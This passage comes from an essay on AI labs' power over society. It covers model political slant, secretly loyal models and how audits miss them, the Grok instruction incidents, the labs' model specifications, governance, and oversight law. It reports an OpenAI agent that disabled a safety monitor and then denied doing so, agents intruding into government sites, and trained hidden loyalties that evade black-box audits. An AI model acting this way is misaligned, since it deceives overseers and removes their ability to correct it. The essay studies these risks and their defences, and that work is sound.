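A lab can also influence culture without trying to persuade anybody, because millions of people take wording and ideas from the same few models. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. The change in vocabulary is harmless, and it doesn't show that anyone's opinions changed.

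Using a model can make people's ideas more alike. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write short stories and let some of them use plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, which gave each writer a good reason to use the model, but those stories were also more like one another.

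Research could be affected in the same way, with more serious results, because governments rely on it. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used coding agents at least weekly. That share was 39% among economists and 6% or less in education and public health. Claude Code was by far the most common agent. Anthropic had recruited people for a study that offered access to its products, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts and Claude users.

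The survey raises the worry that AI's "distinctive analytical choices" could shape how people understand society, but it did not measure whether researchers' choices are converging. As a rough illustration, suppose economists divide evenly between two sound methods for answering a question. Then 39% of them start using an agent that recommends method A, and they follow it 86% of the time, as the analysts in the farm trial did. If the other 61% still divide evenly, method A's share rises from 50% to 64%.

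Readers of the published papers could easily mistake that for a growing expert consensus. If method A also tends to make job losses from AI look smaller, legislators would get a more reassuring picture, even though no economist was dishonest and no lab asked for it. The calculation assumes that economists defer as much on their own subject as the analysts did on an unfamiliar one, which is probably too pessimistic. But the assumption that an agent has stable preferences is realistic, because the farm trial's agent usually made the same choices even without instructions to take sides.

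This kind of influence is harder to counter than an election campaign. An opponent can answer an argument for basic income, but nobody campaigns for a different way of weighting farms in a statistical analysis. The social scientists seemed uneasy about AI. About 70% were more optimistic that it would help people write publishable papers than that it would improve their field.

### Which way the models lean

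If the leading models share a political slant, competition between them won't cancel it out. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On most questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

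Rozado reached a similar result by another method in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024). He gave 24 chatbots 11 political quizzes, and most came out left of centre. Both methods have limits, since people judge slant by their own idea of the middle, and a model that has to pick an answer in a quiz may give a balanced one in conversation. Newer models may also lean less, since labs now test for this.

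A lab's owners could slant its model's answers. In May 2025, Grok suddenly began bringing up South African politics, which showed how crudely a chatbot can start to push a political claim. Most labs say they want to avoid slanted answers. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT should be objective by default and should not hide relevant viewpoints to nudge users. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) likewise promises accurate and balanced answers. OpenAI also bans political advertising on its platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages, but these bans apply to advertisers and customers, so only the promise of objectivity restrains the company itself.

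Training data is another possible source. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that such persuasion exploits imbalances in what the models "know". The errors could come from the text the models learned from, even if no executive wanted them.

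Labs train models to give answers that people rate highly, so the preferences of users and paid raters also influence what models say. Velez and colleagues scored their chatbot's replies with a program that predicts such ratings, and the hidden arguments scored well above the open ones. This suggests that ordinary training discourages lecturing but may not discourage a slant that users find agreeable. In Rozado's quizzes, models that had not yet been trained for conversation showed no clear political lean, though their answers were so incoherent that this is weak evidence. Rozado could also move a model left or right with a modest amount of further training.

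Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. Competing companies with very different owners are unlikely to have coordinated a common lean, so similar data and training are a better explanation. The lean is therefore poor evidence that labs are trying to control public opinion. But Rozado's result means a lab could change the lean cheaply if it wanted to, and a lab that measures a slant and decides to leave it is also making a political choice.

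Outsiders can at least watch for changes in a model's answers. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits in which auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. This should work well for public models, because a chatbot can't persuade people without showing them the argument. An audit could show, for example, that a model's answers on basic income changed in March, but not whether anyone inside the lab ordered the change or who that was.

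## Whom does a model obey?

When someone inside a lab decides to slant a model's answers, the model itself could be the last obstacle if its developer has trained it to refuse such orders. A model that always obeys its developer can be used in a power grab, but one that refuses its developer has some authority of its own. Training models to refuse more could therefore guard against the people who run labs, but it could also add to the risk from the models themselves.

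### A legal order

Suppose a ministry asks Tern, the invented lab, how it should buy AI for the country's tax offices. The ministry could sign one ten-year contract or divide the work among three suppliers. Tern's chief executive orders the lab's internal model to write advice recommending the single contract, which Tern would probably win, and to present it as a neutral assessment. Every figure in the advice will be true, and no law in the country forbids this.

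The trouble with this order is that it passes lobbying off as neutral. Companies have always lobbied, but an official who meets a Tern lobbyist knows who pays the lobbyist. A human policy team might have objected to the order, but a chief executive with an obedient model doesn't need a human team.

If the model refuses, it has overruled the head of the company on a question of business ethics. Most people would probably approve in this case, but the same training will also make the model refuse when it is mistaken. Suppose Tern's managers give 10,000 important orders a year, of which 5 are abuses of power. A model that recognises 80% of abuses and wrongly flags 1% of proper orders will refuse 4 abuses and about 100 proper orders. The numbers are made up, but as long as abuses are rare, even a model that recognises most of them will mostly refuse proper orders.

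The harm from those mistakes depends on how the model refuses. If it declines and gives its reason, an employee can write the report instead or take the matter to the board. If it pretends to comply while doing the job badly, or resists retraining, people can't correct its mistake, and one of the 100 proper orders might be to shut it down. This is a good argument for letting a model decline a task but never obstruct people who want to stop or change it.

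That compromise won't stop a determined chief executive, who can have the model retrained until it complies. But retraining takes time, leaves records and still needs engineers, who may ask what it is for. The refusal forces the chief executive to involve more people, rather as an employee's resignation would. It will offer less protection as models take over the engineers' work, since a model that never refuses may do the retraining.

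### What counts as a secret loyalty

The chief executive could avoid the risk that the model refuses by having the preference for Tern trained into it. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The beneficiary, which they call the principal, might be a hostile state, a lab executive or some other powerful actor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, also includes the condition that someone caused the loyalty intentionally.

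The condition about intent is worth keeping because without it, "secret loyalty" would include a model that had learned to favour its maker by accident. The table distinguishes secret loyalty from other things that can look like it from outside.

| | Favours a specific actor? | Deliberate? | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty: a lab trains its model to favour the chief executive and tells nobody | Yes | Yes | No |
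| Disclosed commercial preference: a shop's assistant recommends the shop's own brand and tells customers so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accidental loyalty: a model picks up a habit of favouring its maker | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary bias: a model's political answers lean left | Usually not | Usually not | Sometimes |
| Other accidental misalignment: an agent learns to cheat on tests | No | No | No |

The order at Tern is a borderline case. It is deliberate, benefits a specific company and stays hidden from the ministry. But it applies to only one job, and anyone at Tern who can read the model's instructions can find it. If the preference were trained into the model, it could affect every later report, and there would be no instruction to find.

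Kwon and colleagues think regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as one a lab writes into its model specification. The singular loyalty in the coup scenarios is also open by definition. Kwon and colleagues also want technical defences against secret loyalties, because someone who installs one does so to avoid that scrutiny.

Accidental loyalty may already exist in a mild form. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a test in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower odds if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A general tendency to please investors would have lowered the odds for all three companies, so this looks like a preference for Anthropic. Nothing in the test suggests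 that anyone at Anthropic intended it.

A model could acquire such a preference without anyone intending it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that loyalty to one's creator is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, and that people and fictional characters in the training text often have this loyalty. Training might also happen to reward answers that suit the chief executive. The essay treats accidental loyalty as less dangerous because nobody is already planning to use it, and most chief executives who discovered it would presumably report it, though the essay's guess is that "at least two" would side with the model instead. But if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, anyone caught making a model loyal to them on purpose could claim it was an accident.

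### Finding a hidden loyalty

Davidson and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that the simple secret loyalties researchers had built were easy to detect, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) shows that testers can miss such loyalties in small trained models. In the same study, checking the training data worked much better and reliably identified the tampered examples. A frontier lab has far more data to check, and the checker must be someone other than the person who tampered with it.

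Defenders have some advantages against a deliberate loyalty that they lack against an accidental one. Someone has to insert it, and may leave traces in the data, the code or the access logs. That person could lose their career and perhaps their freedom, so the threat of punishment can deter them. They also risk handing power to a model with aims of its own, as Filan noted. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* doubts that this risk would deter many people, since some might accept a 90% chance of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

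According to the same essay, auditors also have less to search for. A model's hidden goal could be almost anything, but only a limited number of people and organisations are plausible principals. Auditors can check whether the model treats each one unusually well. Evans's test is a simple version of this, because it keeps the question the same and changes only the company.

A targeted search matters because random sampling can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model favours its maker in 1 out of 10,000 conversations, auditors who read 300 random conversations have a 97% chance of seeing no example. They would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They might still not recognise it, since a single slanted answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer about a competitor.

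To improve on this, Kwon and colleagues propose that researchers build models with known loyalties, try existing detection methods on them and find out which kinds of attack are practical. They also want better protection for the systems that monitor models, and ways to find and remove a loyalty after training. They think governments should buy AI from several suppliers and test each model with tools that its developer didn't supply. A government that did this would be better placed than the council in the Apex scenario, which got both its advice and the means of checking it from one company.

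The most important recommendation for labs is that nobody, including executives, should get access to the training process by default. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains why executives, and states that have agents inside the labs, are a particular worry. Senior leaders can reach the training systems directly and bypass security and monitoring. They will also be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. Unfortunately, the chief executive is better placed than anyone else to block a rule that restricts the chief executive.

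### What happened with Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the best-known examples of a public model favouring its owner or pushing a political line without telling users why.

In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI had added it without approval. xAI removed the instruction.

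In May, Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that early on May 14 someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not publicly name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

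Then in July, soon after the launch of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and saw it search X for Musk's posts on the subject. He found nothing in its instructions that told it to do this, and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI said that Grok, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said because xAI was its developer. The company changed the instructions to tell Grok not to base its answers on the beliefs of xAI or Musk.

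In February and May, somebody wrote the instruction on purpose. That doesn't show that Musk or another executive asked for it, and xAI says that in both cases the people responsible broke its rules. Outsiders have only the company's word for this. But even if xAI is right, one employee could change what a chatbot told the public on a political subject without approval.

The evidence of intent is weaker for July. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but they don't present this as proof of a plot. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that the behavior may have been an accident of training. xAI's explanation fits what Willison found, and a competent plotter would probably have hidden the searches from users. The available evidence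 points to an accidental loyalty, but nobody outside xAI could inspect the training, so outsiders can't rule out that someone had rewarded Grok for agreeing with Musk.

The February change came closer to a secret loyalty, since it was deliberate, undisclosed and useful to two named people. However, it was in written instructions, so users could find it and xAI could delete it. Publishing the instructions is a sensible remedy for that kind of tampering, but it doesn't reveal a preference that comes from training. It also relies on users noticing when something is wrong. Members of the public discovered the problem in all three cases, but they can't use a model that a lab keeps for itself.

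### Three labs' written rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a description of how their models should behave. All three want people to be able to stop the models, but they differ on how far a model should judge the people giving it orders.

Anthropic goes furthest towards telling a model to refuse its own developer. In its January 2026 constitution, the company tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, including Anthropic's own, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The ban is absolute only for extreme seizures of control. In other cases, Claude has to consider how someone is gaining power, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It can also consider that lawmakers may not have anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing laws.

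Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the legal and reputational harm its own conduct could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. If Tern had the same rules, its model should probably agree to argue for the single contract in a document that was openly Tern's, but refuse to call the document neutral. However, this depends on the model's judgment, which people who fear handover don't want to rely on.

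Anthropic tries to make Claude's refusals less dangerous by restricting how it may refuse. Even when Claude withdraws its help from a group that has bypassed the company's official process, it shouldn't deceive people, sabotage work, escape, or resist retraining and shutdown. This compromise lets Claude decline to help but not obstruct, and its weakness is that whoever controls the training can remove the refusal.

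OpenAI gives its models less room to judge. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command consisting of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own idea of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious objection to Anthropic's approach, because when a model appears to refuse out of conscience, the refusal also reflects Anthropic's decision about what millions of people can do.

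OpenAI's Model Spec revision of October 29, 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, added a rule on oversight at the highest level of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), GPT, as the document now calls the model, must accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it feels certain. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not hide relevant information or evade oversight, directly or indirectly. The rule also covers people's control of future models. A model that disagrees with a decision should raise its concern through a proper channel if one exists.

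Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the new section but considers the document similar to the old one overall. He thinks the contrast with Anthropic has, if anything, widened, because OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. He quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines people's agency if it decides for itself what they truly want or which path society should take. GPT may point out what a person has overlooked, but should then leave the decision to them. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself.

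OpenAI relies mainly on promises about its own conduct to address concentrated power. In its *Model Spec* of October 2025, it says it won't allow its models to be used for mass surveillance, manipulation, or "eroding participation in civic processes", and that humanity should control how AI is used. Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged in the new version. They appear in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. OpenAI's leaders can drop such a promise whenever they want, but they would have to retrain a model to remove a trained refusal.

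OpenAI's other answer to concentrated power is to give more people access to AI. This is reasonable for ChatGPT, but it doesn't help with a model used only inside the lab.

The Tern case exposes a gap in these promises. OpenAI says it will never use hidden system messages to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, but a report that staff use an internal model to write for a ministry isn't one of those products. Objectivity is also a default that developers and users can override by explicitly asking the model to take a particular perspective, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under these rules, a GPT model could favour Tern because the chief executive had told it to. It would have better grounds for objecting to the false claim of neutrality, since honesty is one of the Model Spec's five values. But at Tern, the proper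 channel for that objection might lead back to the chief executive.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using it in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

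Requiring models to put human control first clearly addresses the fear that they will take over, but it does little to stop executives from using them to take power. Tern's chief executive is a human in control, so a model could follow that priority perfectly and still write the slanted report. Any rule that models must defer to people must also settle which people, and what happens when those people disagree.

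### Whether the same rules apply inside

Anyone can compare a public model's behaviour with its developer's published rules. Along with its March explanation, OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible. Outsiders can try these scenarios on ChatGPT, but only people with access to an internal model can test it this way.

The published rules may not cover internal models. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes the intended behaviour of the models "that power OpenAI's products", but says its red lines apply "across all deployments". It is unclear whether internal use counts as a deployment. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access Claude models, and says it has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Neither statement shows that a lab uses looser rules internally, but a lab could do so without contradicting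 what it has published.

A lab can also adopt the right rules and end up with a model that doesn't follow them. OpenAI says training may lag behind a revision of the rules or conflict with them, and can't cover every situation. It adds that a model may behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. Constantin reports that an OpenAI agent took out a safety monitor and then said it hadn't, an incident the company disclosed in the week before the October revision.

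The lab's own staff are currently best able to check whether internal versions follow the published rules. Some outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI too, on terms the labs agreed to. Besides a model to test, these evaluators would need a list of every version in use, including those without the usual refusals, and a record of who can run each one and with what instructions. They would also need a way to confirm that the list was complete. Otherwise, an evaluator could test Tern's policy model for weeks and find it fair, even though the chief executive's report came from another copy with one extra line in its instructions.

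## Who can overrule the people who run a lab?

If an evaluator found the extra line in the instructions of the Tern chief executive's model, somebody with the power to act on it would still have to do so. In principle, a lab's owners, board and employees can overrule its chief executive, and so can a court or a government. But most of them know only what managers tell them about internal models, and some owe their positions to the chief executive.

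### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, but people who buy them get almost no say in running the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes two special shares that divide control. The seven co-founders jointly hold one, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company, so they can weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'.

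The voting power of Anthropic's founders doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that together they own roughly 10% of the company. After they give away the 80% they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote. No founder can cast that vote alone. If a majority of them can't agree, it is divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. It lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

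That leaves the trust as the main check on the founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They couldn't order staff to switch off a model or forbid the chief executive to use one. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the board would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This process could work against a slow drift from the company's mission, but it is a poor defence against anything done within a week.

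The trust fills four of the seven board seats, but loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from early October, notes that one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, two of them Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so if the board had split evenly over whether to overrule Dario Amodei, he could have cast the deciding vote unless he stood aside. The trustees could have restored the trust's majority by filling the seat.

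It is also hard to tell who can overrule the trust. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune in June that a supermajority of investors could abolish it (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Fried approved, because he thought trustees who know they can lose their jobs are less likely to act recklessly. But loops found no such power in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, also describes a trust that can block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

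Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. For decisions like this, employees get their own class of share, which carries votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as a tie-breaker. The plan gives staff a formal say that few companies offer. But if the trust wanted to slow Anthropic down, employees would hold the deciding votes, and their savings are largely in Anthropic stock.

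Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. His criticism is fair if the trust has to judge whether a new model is safe to deploy, but a former central banker may be as useful as a machine learning researcher for spotting an abuse of power.

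Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. A separate board committee on safety and risk consists of two directors whom the trust appointed.

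Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but funders can have influence without a vote. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). These targets would give Anthropic a reason to sell more, which isn't the kind of restraint that people worried about the lab want.

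### Control at the other labs

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty, so a person harmed by an AI system would need other legal grounds to sue.

At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. Formally, that is more power than Anthropic's trust has. However, Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the Foundation can hardly review the board's decisions independently. Fried also told her that Altman selected the current board. The two state attorneys general who approved the structure in October 2025 require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, which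 gives them a reason to ask questions.

The other large American labs have nothing like this. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, because his shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. Both men are also chief executives, and no other owner could dismiss them.

Google DeepMind is different because it belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has superiors who can overrule him, but they may not do so in the way the public would like. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

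### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI is the only lab where the board's power over the chief executive has really been tested. Its nonprofit board had full legal control and no duty to investors. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. By the following Wednesday, Altman was returning and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

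Nobody seriously disputed the right of OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman. The board lost because the people who could build the models were free to leave and could get jobs elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's return to Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force". Many employees also had a financial reason to want him back, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

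Accounts differ on how far safety concerns led the board to remove Altman. Gioino writes that they were reportedly part of the reason. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the removal concluded in 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of the products. Former directors testified in a 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a board needs to be able to trust what the chief executive tells it in order to oversee safety.

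*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that OpenAI's directors made things worse by their own standards. It compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever then gave that company permanent rights to sell it there, which the directors had wanted to prevent. Similarly, Altman stayed at OpenAI, while the directors who cared most about safety left, followed by several leading researchers.

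By Fried and Reiter's count, only three companies have had such guardians, and the trust at the third, Anthropic, has not yet faced a serious conflict. Three cases are too few to show that the idea can't work. OpenAI's directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff almost no explanation and had no successor the staff would accept. A board with a documented case and some support among senior researchers might have won.

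OpenAI has since changed the board's members, its own legal form and the Foundation's role, but a future board could still dismiss the chief executive only if enough employees stayed to keep the company worth running.

### Employees who refuse

OpenAI's employees saved their chief executive's job in 2023, but employees can also restrain a chief executive by objecting, leaving, or telling someone outside. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the seven former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 had left mainly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders with the technology. OpenAI lost some of its best researchers and gained a competitor, but their departure didn't stop the company.

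Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety in September 2026. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. Eleven days later it paused general releases of new frontier models, though outsiders can't tell whether the protest influenced the decision. One resignation among more than 5,000 employees does little to reduce a company's capacity, but the person who leaves can tell others what they know.

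Labs have sometimes made it expensive for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, and has said the stock was worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

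California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect on January 1, 2026, gives some employees better protection. A lab may not punish them for telling the authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. The largest labs must also run an anonymous channel for such reports and pass them on to their directors. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so they would not cover a lobbyist who learned that the chief executive was presenting a model's sales pitch as neutral advice. Older laws that protect people who report crimes would not apply at Tern either, because the order there was legal.

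Internal warnings aren't much of a check if they go no further than the person whose decisions are in question. According to Görgen, the OpenAI employees who warned managers about unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face hack identified Greg Brockman, the company's president, as the person responsible for day-to-day security decisions.

Automation weakens all of this, because fewer people need to know. Suppose each person who learns of an abusive plan has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

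| People who must know of the plan | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 98% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 5 | 10% |

The first figure is too high because people talk to each other and lose their nerve together. The important part is the drop from 200 people to 5, which a lab can achieve just by giving the work to AI agents, without intimidating anybody.

AI agents could help either side in a fight between a board and a chief executive. If agents had done most of OpenAI's work when the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the threat of 770 resignations would have been weaker, and the board might have got its way. Or Altman might have kept control of the agents and carried on without the board. The outcome could have depended on which side controlled access to the agents.

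### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators could notice some of the things that employees are no longer there to notice. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members the kind of access its employees have. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Transluce's researchers had found intrusions by OpenAI's agents into US government sites, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

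| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Can the lab block a report? | No | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What can the lab remove? | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

METR's position at Anthropic is stronger because someone with an employee's access can follow up an odd remark in a meeting or a strange log entry, while an assessor with a fixed scope mostly answers the questions in the contract. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to all overlook the same thing. METR now works at both labs, so it is the only outside organisation well placed to compare them, but a mistake in its methods would affect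 both.

The right to delay or redact a report matters more in AI than in a slower industry. If OpenAI got a two-month delay, the report might describe a model that its staff had already replaced. Redactions for confidentiality could also remove what outsiders most need to know, such as how many people can use a version of the model that lacks the usual refusals.

The evaluator METR shows some signs of independence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR as questioning the methods of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have questioned the methods.

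Evaluators such as METR have less power than bank examiners. An examiner has a legal right to enter a bank and works for an agency that can fine it or restrict its business. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it can publish what it finds but can't order anyone to stop. Evaluators also study what models might do much more than what executives do with them. They may be most useful as a check on executives when they inform someone who has the power to act, such as the trust, a legislature or a court.

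### What the law requires

Since April 2025, when Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, California and New York have passed laws that cover it. The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for labs to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also covers it, though less directly.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
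|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 |
| Internal deployment | Labs publish how they manage catastrophic risk from it and send the state regular summaries, normally every three months | Close to California's rules, after amendments | Labs assess risk throughout a model's life, but the main report is due when the model reaches the EU market |
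| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For anyone worried about secret models, the most useful part of California's SB 53 is the requirement that labs send summaries to the state, which applies even to models they never release. But the lab writes the summaries itself, and the state keeps them out of public records. A lab has to publish a fuller report on a new model only when it makes that model available to others, and no official can tell a lab to stop using a model.

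A lab must follow the safety framework that it publishes under SB 53, but it decides what goes in. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a lab can't foresee every use of a model it hasn't built. But the legal duty to follow a framework does little for the public if the lab can leave out any binding commitments.

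SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The drafters had accidents and terrorists in mind, and an executive who used an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign or mislead a ministry would fall far short of that definition.

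A $1 million fine is also small for Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The European penalty is large enough to matter, but the AI Act applies only to models that companies place on the EU market. It largely exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. A research model that never leaves California could fall outside the Act altogether. Meta also refused to sign the code, and xAI accepted only its chapter on safety and security.

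### The White House commitment

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. The four-point plan centres on audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its standards are voluntary, and Trump called it "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

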